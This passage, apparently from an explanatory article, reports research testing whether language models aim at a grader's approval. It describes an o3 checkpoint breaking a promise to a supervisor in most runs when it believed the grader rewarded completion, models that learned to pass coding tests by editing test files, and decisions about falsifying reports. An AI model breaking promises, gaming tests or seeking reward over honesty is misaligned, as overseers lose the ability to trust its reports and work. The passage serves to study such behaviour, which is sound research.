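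Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed through training instead of the prompt. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI acting on it, so the copies couldn't imitate the behavior.

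The documents need two parties with opposite preferences because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials with only one party, the researchers told a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European law favored a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law and adopted the style. When the documents say the leadership wants the opposite, the model can't make that inference.

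In one test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use an editing tool that it needs to complete its coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint (saved copy) from the training of OpenAI's o3, neither of which had received safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87 percent of runs when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and in 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent.

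A model with only a habit of finishing tasks would have broken its promise about equally often in both conditions. A model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often when the grader wanted honesty. The late checkpoint did neither, so its choice depended on what it believed the grader wanted. The gap between conditions was 78 points for the late checkpoint and 16 for the early one. The early checkpoint's gap is probably also real, since about 300 runs per condition leave an uncertainty of about 7 points, though that figure excludes any variation from repeating the training on the documents. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second task, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports.

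The researchers had first used the method on harmless choices in coding style, such as writing a list in one line or building it with a loop. Across four checkpoints and 14 kinds of test, the models' preference for the grader's style tended to grow during training. Preferences in pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The preference for the grader's style grew clearly on some tests, but results were mixed on others, including more realistic programming exercises.

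They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests, both of which had learned to pass by editing the test files. For each, they compared how closely the model's choice between one-line lists and loops followed the grader, before and after the training that rewarded exploits.

| Model | Choice | Gap before further training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, early and late checkpoints | Breaking a promise | 16 points | 78 points |
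| gpt-oss-120b, before and after exploit training | Coding style | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after exploit training | Coding style | 2 points | 15 points |

The last two rows illustrate Mallen's argument. Both models learned the same exploit, editing their test files, but only gpt-oss-120b came to follow the grader's preferences strongly on an unrelated question, a difference that the exploit alone would not have revealed. Redwood Research also had the impression that this model reasoned more explicitly about reward. Part of the difference may come from the documents, which concerned OpenAI and its grader and may have been less relevant to Kimi, a model from another company.

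Training on documents changes the model's weights, so these are not strictly frozen-policy tests. But the documents gave no reward for any behavior, so the tests are much closer to frozen than retraining with a new grader would be. The researchers didn't broadly check whether the documents had changed the models in other ways. The method also gave some wrong answers. A model that the researchers had deliberately trained to please users showed a slight preference for the grader in three of four test settings. The o3 evidence comes from one training run, and the published model may behave differently from checkpoints without safety training.

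The results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Turner's view, in which a model never takes reward into account. They fit a weaker version, since language models know about graders before reinforcement learning and training may strengthen reasoning that uses this knowledge. They also don't meet Turner's standard for proving him wrong, because the models chose what they thought the grader would reward and didn't interfere with the reward signal. The test corresponds to changing the judge's taste in the hand experiment. It separates an aim at the judge's approval from a habit, but not from an aim at the reward, since in the documents the grader's approval brings the reward. It also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

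Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated computer system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that developers will then decide not to deploy it. An AI that wants to be deployed should refuse, and so should one that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims, so developers can't tell from a refusal which of the two they have. The AI might also not believe the offer, especially if developers have trained earlier versions not to accept it.

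It is harder for a model to detect a change to its internal state than a staged offer. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signals in Claude Fable 5 that differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were hard to exploit. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of a grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model was using what it knew about the grader. But almost any interference with a network can make it perform worse, so to attribute the fall to that knowledge, we would need to know how much weakening an unrelated representation by the same amount lowers the reward.
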